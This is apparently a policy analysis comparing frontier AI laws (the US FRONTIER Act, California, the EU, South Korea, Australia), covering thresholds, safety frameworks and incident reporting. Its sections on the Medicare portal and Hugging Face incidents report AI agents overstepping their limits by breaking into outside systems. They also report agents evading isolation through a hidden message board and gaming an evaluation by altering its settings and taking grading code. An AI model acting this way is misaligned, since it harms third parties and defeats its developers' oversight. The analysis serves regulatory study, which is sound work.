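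3. **It evades control.** The model escapes the control of its developer or of a user, for example by copying itself to computers that neither of them runs.

The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would seem to include military uses, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not contribute materially.

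Some serious harms fall outside this definition. If an AI agent scammed 10,000 people out of $150,000 each, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but it is doubtful whether 10,000 thefts would count as a "single incident". A crime in which a person directs the model at every step does not fit the second category, because a human is overseeing the model. The first category might still apply if the model helped to build a cyber weapon. Property can be intangible, so stolen cryptocurrency presumably counts, but a fall in share prices does not.

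An incident in June 2026 shows how high the bar is. An OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The model arguably evaded control, but the government said the data was aggregated and included no personal details, so the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the incident would matter mainly as evidence of what a similar model might do in a more dangerous setting.

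The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers four kinds of systemic risk. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control) have rough counterparts in the FRONTIER Act, but the fourth, harmful manipulation of people, does not. A model that is very good at mass persuasion could therefore pose a systemic risk under the EU code without posing a catastrophic risk under the US bill.

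### Three invented companies

The tests are easier to compare when applied to particular companies. The three below are invented, and each offers its model in every jurisdiction.

Alder is a profitable software company. It trained its best model with 6×10^25 operations, and over the past three years it had $9 billion in revenue and spent $2 billion on AI.

Birch is a research laboratory with wealthy investors. It trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and spent $4 billion on AI over three years. Its revenue is $10 million, because it has sold almost nothing and money from investors doesn't count as revenue.

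Cedar's largest model took 2×10^27 operations, and the company had $200 billion in revenue and spent $60 billion on AI over the same period.

| Rules | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Outside | Lowest tier only | Highest tier |
| California, New York and Illinois | Outside | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Large frontier developer |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk; can rebut | Same | Same, though a rebuttal is unlikely to succeed |
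| South Korea | Below the compute threshold | Above it; the other conditions decide | Above it; the other conditions decide |
| Australia's plan | Unclear | Probably inside | Inside |

Alder's revenue makes no difference under the US rules, because revenue counts only if a company has a frontier model. But Alder could get one without training a new model. Another 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on its existing model would bring the total to 1.1×10^26, and Alder would immediately become a large frontier developer. It would not be a very large frontier developer, because although its revenue is high enough, its spending is $8 billion too low.

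Birch is the more worrying case. It used five times as much compute as Alder to train its model and spends four times what the large tier requires, but it stays in the lowest tier because its revenue is too low. A single $45 million licensing deal would raise its revenue to $55 million and move it up the next month, although its model would be no more dangerous.

The $50 million revenue test mainly adds an exemption for rich laboratories with nothing to sell. These might include a company that keeps its best model in-house to speed up its own research. Such a company would not owe a transparency report either, since the bill requires one only on deployment. The revenue test may be there to protect start-ups and universities, but very few of those spend $1 billion on AI, and the spending test already excludes the rest. Removing the revenue test would therefore close this gap with little effect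 on small companies.

### Is 10^26 still the right threshold?

Alder may resemble real frontier developers more closely than the sponsors expected. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

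The bill includes reinforcement learning in its total. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has clarified that the company's figure does too, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations while several of its Opus models took less.

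If that guess is right, Anthropic would be a frontier developer and the bill would cover its largest models, but many of its other models would fall outside it. The transparency report and the safety framework apply to frontier models, so Anthropic could release a new Opus model below the threshold without either. If every Claude model is below the threshold, the bill would not cover Anthropic at all. That seems unlikely, and it would be an odd result, because Anthropic is one of the companies that any frontier law is meant to regulate.

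The threshold will probably miss more of the capable models as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. If that trend continues, a developer could match a current 10^26 model with about 1.7×10^25 operations in one year and 2.8×10^24 in two. After about 15 months, an equivalent model would fall below even the EU's threshold. These figures are rough, since the pace could change and may differ between kinds of task, but even a much slower trend would weaken the threshold within a few years.

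The total can also leave out some of the computation used to develop a model. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, data generated by other models, and later training in reasoning, which regulators often don't count. The FRONTIER Act counts the later training but does not mention generated data or the computation used to train the larger model in a distillation. A recital in the EU AI Act does mention synthetic data generation. Reasoning models also do much of their computation when they answer a question, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, and no measure of training compute can include that.

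Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary for AI Security to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not to lower them. A review is due at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted", and any new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

This fits badly with the criteria in the same section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and must account for advances in algorithms and hardware. These advances usually reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models at 5×10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, he or she would have to ask Congress to amend the act to cover them.

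The sponsors were probably thinking of the opposite problem, that as companies buy more chips, more models will pass any fixed threshold, including models well behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI has projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. An agency that can raise the thresholds but not lower them could keep the law from spreading to ordinary companies without being able to extend its own reach. But if public estimates of compute are as inflated as Kaplan suggests, forecasts based on them may also be too high.

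Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to regulate only the handful of leading models, it should rise as those models use more compute. If they want to regulate every model that could cause a catastrophe, it should fall as such models become cheaper to make. The criteria in the FRONTIER Act suggest that it aims to cover every model that could cause a catastrophe, but the power it grants is better suited to regulating only the leading models.

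### The case for compute, and the alternatives

Compute still has advantages as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can tell before training whether the law will apply. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes longer and can't begin until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also partly check a compute figure against chip purchases and data centre capacity.

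California's legislature wrote these qualities into its law. Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must aim for tests that are simple, that a company can apply early, and that others can verify. It must also follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so they will be among the first official responses to Kaplan's figures.

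*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues more generally that more compute tended to mean more risk. Developers had been reaching new capabilities through ever larger training runs, and many of those capabilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for harm. The paper still advises regulators to update the thresholds over time and to use other measures alongside them. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the link between compute and risk but does not break it, because Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

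The Center for Data Innovation would replace the fixed number with a definition based on capabilities. Congress would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to write the definition with advice from industry and update it regularly. A model that can help make a weapon would then be covered however cheaply its developer trained it. The Center is at least as worried about covering harmless models as about missing dangerous ones, because developers of harmless models would pay for audits and reports they do not need.

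A capability test also has drawbacks. Developers could not be sure whether the law covered them until late in training, and a company might avoid looking for abilities that would bring it under the law. Coverage would also depend on which capabilities the test includes. The June order, for example, focuses narrowly on cyber capabilities.

A law could instead use a relative threshold, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that this would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, while the number above a fixed threshold would grow. A relative threshold would suit a law about the leading models, but it would work less well against a fixed danger, because it rises with every record run while the cost of building a dangerous model falls.

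AI companies have been discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Unlike compute, it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to do things like write code and solve science problems. Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool but says it has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A legislature would face the same drawbacks if it used loss to define the frontier.

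California may abandon narrow coverage. In November a state report proposed baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature applied the standards to literally all AI companies, they would cover Alder and thousands of companies whose models could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. Whoever drafts the bill will probably restore some threshold.

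The EU's system handles these difficulties best of those now in force. The compute threshold gives developers an early warning, the rebuttal exempts harmless models, and designation covers dangerous ones that took little compute. But because designation is at the Commission's discretion, a company below 10^25 operations cannot be certain that its model will not be designated. The system also works only if the Commission has enough experts to judge capabilities well. Congress could get part of the benefit with a smaller change, by allowing the Under Secretary to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it.

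### Open-weight and foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it. If a company first sells access to a model and later releases the weights, the release can also count as a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report.

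The rules are less clear for someone who then adapts the model. Suppose a small company downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The result still has more than 10^26 operations behind it, so it looks like a frontier model. Under California's law, the small company is clearly not a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must have used that much computing power itself. The FRONTIER Act's wording is less explicit but probably leads to the same result. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

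The EU AI Act relieves open-source developers of some paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. The US government's voluntary reviews do not cover any open models.

Foreign developers fall under the FRONTIER Act if they operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which in US law includes trade between the US and other countries. A Chinese laboratory with a model above the threshold would be covered if it sells access to Americans, but not if it serves only its home market. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based. EconoTimes describes Australia's plan as covering companies "seeking to operate in the country", which makes sense because Australia imports nearly all its frontier AI.

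A law that applies to a foreign company can be hard to enforce, especially for open weights. If a Chinese developer posts a model online and has no US office, staff or customers, an American regulator has few ways to penalize it. An American cloud company that hosts the model did not train it, so it is not a frontier developer. Many Americans could therefore use a frontier model for which nobody within reach of US courts has any duty under the bill.

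The compute threshold makes it even harder to regulate foreign developers. A US regulator cannot easily check how much computation a laboratory in another country used, and a developer that distils a leading American model can come close to its abilities with much less computation. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with under 10^26 operations, developers some months behind can probably stay below that figure too.

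## What must the developer of a frontier model do?

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act contains most of a developer's duties, which increase with the company's size. The table lists the main duties and deadlines in the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
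| Report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary for AI Security | Every frontier developer | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe the incident occurred |
| Tell law enforcement about an incident that puts lives at imminent risk | Every frontier developer | 24 hours after discovery |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the company becomes large, whichever is later |
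| Register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee | Large developers | Same as for the safety framework |
| Justify a significant change to the safety framework | Large developers | 30 days after the change |
| Send a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule |

The duties would start at different times. Section 4 sets no delayed start date for transparency reports, so they would presumably begin on enactment. Incident reports depend on a confidential reporting channel, which the Under Secretary has 180 days to set up. Safety frameworks come last, so for up to a year the public could read reports on individual models without seeing the rules their developers apply.

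To register, a large developer files a statement that names its offices, contacts and main owners (anyone with 5% or more of a private company, or 50% or more of a listed one). It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that section 4 gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a company that files the right information and pays.

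### Writing a safety framework and following it

A large developer's safety framework must apply to all its frontier models and explain how the company:

- sets the risk thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests models against them
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally
- brings in a third party to assess the risks and the safeguards
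- protects unpublished weights
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure that its own staff follow the framework
- reviews and updates the framework, which it must consider doing at least once a year

Several leading developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. The main legal change is that a developer would also have to "comply with" its framework. A company that promised to test whether each model can help with biological weapons and then skipped the test would break federal law, even if no harm followed. An outside auditor would check compliance every year.

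The developer still chooses its own thresholds, and its lawyers will probably prefer vague ones because a precise commitment is easier to break. The Under Secretary's rules on the minimum contents of a framework could counter this, for example by requiring measurable thresholds, but it is less clear whether the rules could set the thresholds themselves. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which suggests that the sponsors did not intend it to go that far.

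The rule on changes is also weak. A developer has 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons, so it could relax a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old one, and explain the change weeks later. Requiring developers to publish their reasons before a change takes effect would fix this with little extra work.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act briefly states the legal duties of every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

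Under the code, a signatory must complete its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, but the public may get only a summary. The American FRONTIER Act instead requires the company to publish the document on its website, with redactions.

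South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a covered developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life. The developer must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not require a public framework, so Koreans depend on the ministry to notice a poor one, while in the US a journalist or a rival could do so.

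### Assessing a model before release and internal use

A frontier model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. The developer's staff may use it to write code and run experiments, often with weaker safeguards than customers get, and it may act on its own for hours at a time. Both incidents described below began with this kind of internal use.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding whether to use a model internally or release it. It must also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. At the current pace of AI development, a company could train a model, use it widely and replace it between two summaries.

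The bill leaves the release decision to the developer. Even if an assessment finds that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer may release it unless its own framework forbids that. New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a version of its frontier law that would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped this ban in March 2026, when it adopted California's wording.

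The EU has kept something closer to a ban. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the code, signatories must set their own criteria in advance for what level of each risk is acceptable, and justify those criteria to the AI Office. They may proceed with development, release or use only if the risks meet the criteria.

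One weakness of the EU rules is that the AI Act mostly covers models on the European market. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, but a company that keeps its best model in-house and never sells it in Europe may have no duties there.

### Securing the weights

The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to explain, among other things, how the developer protects unpublished weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". The developer must also follow its framework, so weak security could break the law, but only if the company had promised something stronger. The bill sets no minimum level of security, and a developer in the lowest tier, such as the invented laboratory Birch, would not have to promise anything.

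Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. To make this concrete, the code has each signatory name the attackers it intends to keep out, who must include insiders and non-state outside groups. It does not require every company to withstand the best state hackers. That is understandable, since probably no company could do so today, but those hackers are also among the most likely thieves. South Korea's statute has no separate rule on model weights.

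These rules cover people who try to get at the model. Containment means keeping a model from getting out of its test environment and attacking someone else's computers, and a company could protect its weights very well but contain its models poorly. The FRONTIER Act does not mention containment. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add it and pushed for a committee vote on the bill in September.

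### Transparency reports and redactions

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, must provide a transparency report. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. It must also describe any assessment of catastrophic risk the developer made under its safety framework, the results, and how far third parties were involved.

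Trahan's office describes the report as covering the model's capabilities, but the list in the bill does not include them. A reader would learn how good the model is at virology only if the risk assessment covered it, and for the smallest tier there may be no assessment. Birch, for example, has no duty to write a safety framework, so it could truthfully report that it had made no assessments under one. The public would then learn which languages the model supports, but very little about whether it is dangerous.

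A developer may not knowingly make a false or misleading statement in a transparency report, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. This rule does not cover the safety framework. Other laws partly cover false statements in the framework, since lying to a federal agency is already a crime and consumer protection law may apply to false claims made to the public.

A developer that first deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can delay publishing its report, as long as it sends the report to the Under Secretary immediately. This would suit the administration's arrangement for giving "trusted partners" early access.

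The developer can redact anything it publishes under section 4 to protect:

- its trade secrets, cybersecurity or methods of preventing risk
- public safety or national security
- its ability to comply with federal or state law

The developer must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted material for at least five years, and give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The grounds for redaction are sensible, because a detailed account of how a model almost helped to make a pathogen should not be published. But "risk-prevention mechanisms" could describe most of what is interesting in a safety framework. For the assessments of very large developers by licensed bodies, the bill permits redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and lets officials dispute them. Section 4 neither limits redactions in this way nor lets officials dispute them, although the Under Secretary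 could set standards for the justifications by rule.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models of all kinds, including many with no systemic risk. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the regulator
- give other companies the information they need to build on the model
- have a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training data

The FRONTIER Act does not address copyright or training data. For models with systemic risk, the code also requires a detailed report to the AI Office before release. A signatory acting in good faith can sometimes deliver this report up to 15 business days late, but provides an interim report first. South Korea requires no equivalent public report on each frontier model.

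### Reporting incidents

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, which makes the short deadline more realistic.

Reports are confidential. The Under Secretary must review every developer's report and, from 2028, give Congress and the president an annual summary without company names. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports. Section 4 does not require a developer to tell the victim, so if a model broke into a hospital's computers without putting anyone in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within three days, but the hospital might never be told.

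Article 55 sets no number of days and requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay". The code has a different deadline for each kind of harm:

| Incident | First report under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

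The American bill's deadline for reporting stolen weights is two days shorter. It is also much shorter than the 15 days California's law generally allows. South Korea's act requires a system for handling incidents but sets no fixed deadline for reporting them.

### Protecting whistleblowers

All these duties depend on what the company chooses to write down. If managers decide that an event was not a loss of control, officials may never hear of it unless an employee tells them.

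Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. It lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could do so too, but it does not stop a company from firing an employee for reporting. The Under Secretary "may" review reports from the public but is not required to. An employee would also have to judge whether the event meets the legal definition, which can be hard, as the Hugging Face case shows.

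California's law forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Signatories of the code also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities, and to remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year. South Korea's AI Basic Act has no comparable clause.

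The gap in the federal bill's whistleblower protection is hard to justify. Protecting whistleblowers would put very little burden on a law-abiding company, and it would give the Under Secretary a source of information that the developer does not control. Congress may have meant to leave the subject to a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

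### Australia's six duties and the Medicare incident

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for safety and security standards that would bind all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describe the main contents. The plan has six duties, which include requirements to:

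- assess the risks of their models
- disclose a safety and security framework, and keep the disclosures up to date
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

Australia's list is close to the FRONTIER Act's, though it would apparently extend outside evaluation to every covered company. The government has not yet announced most of the difficult details, including how many hours "rapidly" means, which incidents count and how strong the security must be. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

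The small Medicare incident in June prompted the plan. The OpenAI agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of some program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

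| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of "billions" of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
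| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |

White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June, which it still was in the US. So the government was first notified 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard three months after it. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese complained about the delay.

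The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), reached a similar view. It found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident. That helps to explain why the news took nine days to get from a public inbox to the people in charge. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents.

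A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and the incident had qualified, the 72-hour reporting period would have started by 12 August, and the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The delay in finding the incident would still have been legal, because a developer does not have to report what it has not noticed. The report would also have gone to the US government, with no duty to tell the Australian government.

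### Would the Hugging Face break-in be reportable?

A more serious incident came a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

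Under the bill, an event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four criteria. The table applies these criteria to both incidents, assuming the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Limb of the definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Only if the agents reached the weights of an OpenAI frontier model | No |
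| Harm from a catastrophic risk that came true | No | No |
| Loss of control of the model | Probably | Arguably |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Arguably | No sign of it |

A break-in at Hugging Face probably does not meet the criterion on weights, even though the site stores a great many of them. Few of the models there are likely to have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and a developer has to report only incidents involving its own frontier models. A break-in alone does not meet the criterion on harm either, which requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

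"Loss of control" is the most natural description of what happened, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and hundreds of them cooperated to attack another company. But the bill does not define the phrase, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company still had control because it could have shut the agents down at any time. I find this reading too narrow to be useful, since a company would then have nothing to report until it could no longer stop its own model.

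California's law sets a higher threshold. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in would not qualify on that ground.

The part on deception has the most conditions. It applies only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Using a hidden message board to defeat isolation looks like subversion of controls, and so does changing the evaluation settings. Whether the conduct was deceptive depends on details such as whether the agents disguised their messages or only used a channel that nobody was watching.

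Evaluations "designed to elicit such behavior" are also exempt. Developers often test whether a model will lie to them, and reporting every lie these tests elicit would be pointless. The exception probably does not cover the OpenAI case, because "such behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and the agents' evaluation was designed to test hacking skill. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the hack as inadvertent and autonomous, which also suggests that OpenAI did not set out to elicit it.

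On balance, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in within 72 hours, mainly as a loss of control, though a company that wanted to stay silent could have made a case for not reporting it.

Trahan's revision of 19 November makes that argument much weaker. It adds near misses, so a developer could no longer avoid a report by showing that it regained control in time or that the damage was small. The Medicare incident would also be more likely to require a report. The revision also covers incidents that a developer should have known about, so OpenAI could have been late to report well before 12 August if a competent company would have spotted the breach sooner. This gives developers a reason to watch their agents closely, whereas under the July text a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

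The drawback is uncertainty. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if even one run in a million were a near miss, each billion would produce 1,000 reports. A new office could easily miss the important ones. The Under Secretary would need to define a near miss fairly narrowly, perhaps by limiting it to cases where a model reached systems outside the company or defeated a safeguard meant to prevent catastrophic harm.

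### Disclosure and levels of safety

A developer can meet a duty to disclose by publishing its framework and reporting its incidents on time, and still release a dangerous model. A duty to be safe would forbid that release. A duty to follow its own rules falls between the two, and how much it demands depends on the rules the developer has set.

| Framework | Disclose | Follow its own rules | Reach a required level of safety |
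|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, mostly in public | Yes, for large developers | No direct duty |
| California's law | Yes, mostly in public | Yes, for large developers | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, mostly to the regulator | Yes, for signatories | Yes, in general terms |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, to the ministry | Not a separate duty | Yes, a general duty to reduce risks |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes, to government standards |
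| Australia's plan | Yes | Not announced | Promised, but not yet defined |

Japan's act imposes none of these duties on frontier developers and mainly expects companies to cooperate with government policy.

The FRONTIER Act sets a standard for adequate safety, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Many people would not accept that gamble, particularly those who would bear the damage without sharing in the benefits.

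A very large developer must hire a licensed body to judge whether it meets this standard, and must respond in writing to any recommendations. Failing to meet the standard is not itself a violation under the bill's sections on transparency and verification. The pressure to meet it would come from publicity and, if the danger were imminent, from an emergency order.

The EU's duty to mitigate risk is stronger on paper, because the Commission can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company fully followed its own framework. How much this matters in practice depends on whether officials are willing to overrule a developer about its own model. They will usually know less about the model than the developer does, so they will rely heavily on the same disclosures that the American bill requires.

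## What must companies and public bodies that deploy AI do?

A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities but usually doesn't know what each customer will do with it. Lawmakers who regulate deployers have therefore mostly based the duties on how a system is used, not on its training compute. If a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a mortgage, which can keep someone from buying a home, these rules can apply even if the model is small. They mostly don't apply to a frontier model that drafts the bank's newsletters.

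Deployers in the most sensitive fields also already have regulators. South Korea's Financial Services Commission, for example, set up checks on AI credit scoring in April 2023, nearly three years before the country's AI Basic Act took effect. The commission examines whether credit bureaus manage their data properly and have good reasons for the algorithms and variables they choose. Drafters of AI laws must decide whether to add to such rules or rely on them, and Japan mostly relies on them.

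### The EU's duties for high-risk uses

Most deployer duties in the EU AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are used for listed sensitive purposes, which the law firm Cobalt says include recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and border control.

The text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

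- follow the provider's instructions, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and if it seems to present a risk, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them
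- tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace

The requirement of authority matters most for oversight. A clerk who sees a score but may not overrule it isn't overseeing anything.

Public authorities may use a high-risk system only if it is listed in an EU database. Police who want to search recorded footage for a particular suspect's face must ask a court or similar authority for permission within 48 hours.

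Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. They then send the results to the national market surveillance authority but do not have to wait for its approval. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants is exempt, which is odd because recruitment is on the list of sensitive uses.

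### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for sensitive uses just before they were due to start, in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
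| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The EU's reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce them were both behind schedule. Companies would have had to comply without knowing in detail what the rules required. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that even the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July.

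The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which applies to deployers of every kind of AI. They must still support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it (Data Protection Report, 2026).

The exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. A private company's high-risk system already on the market before the new date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties. The exemption may be short for systems built on frontier models, because developers replace those models often, but this depends largely on whether swapping in a newer model counts as a significant change.

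The EU's data protection regulation covers part of the gap. Since 2018 it has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### South Korea's high-impact AI

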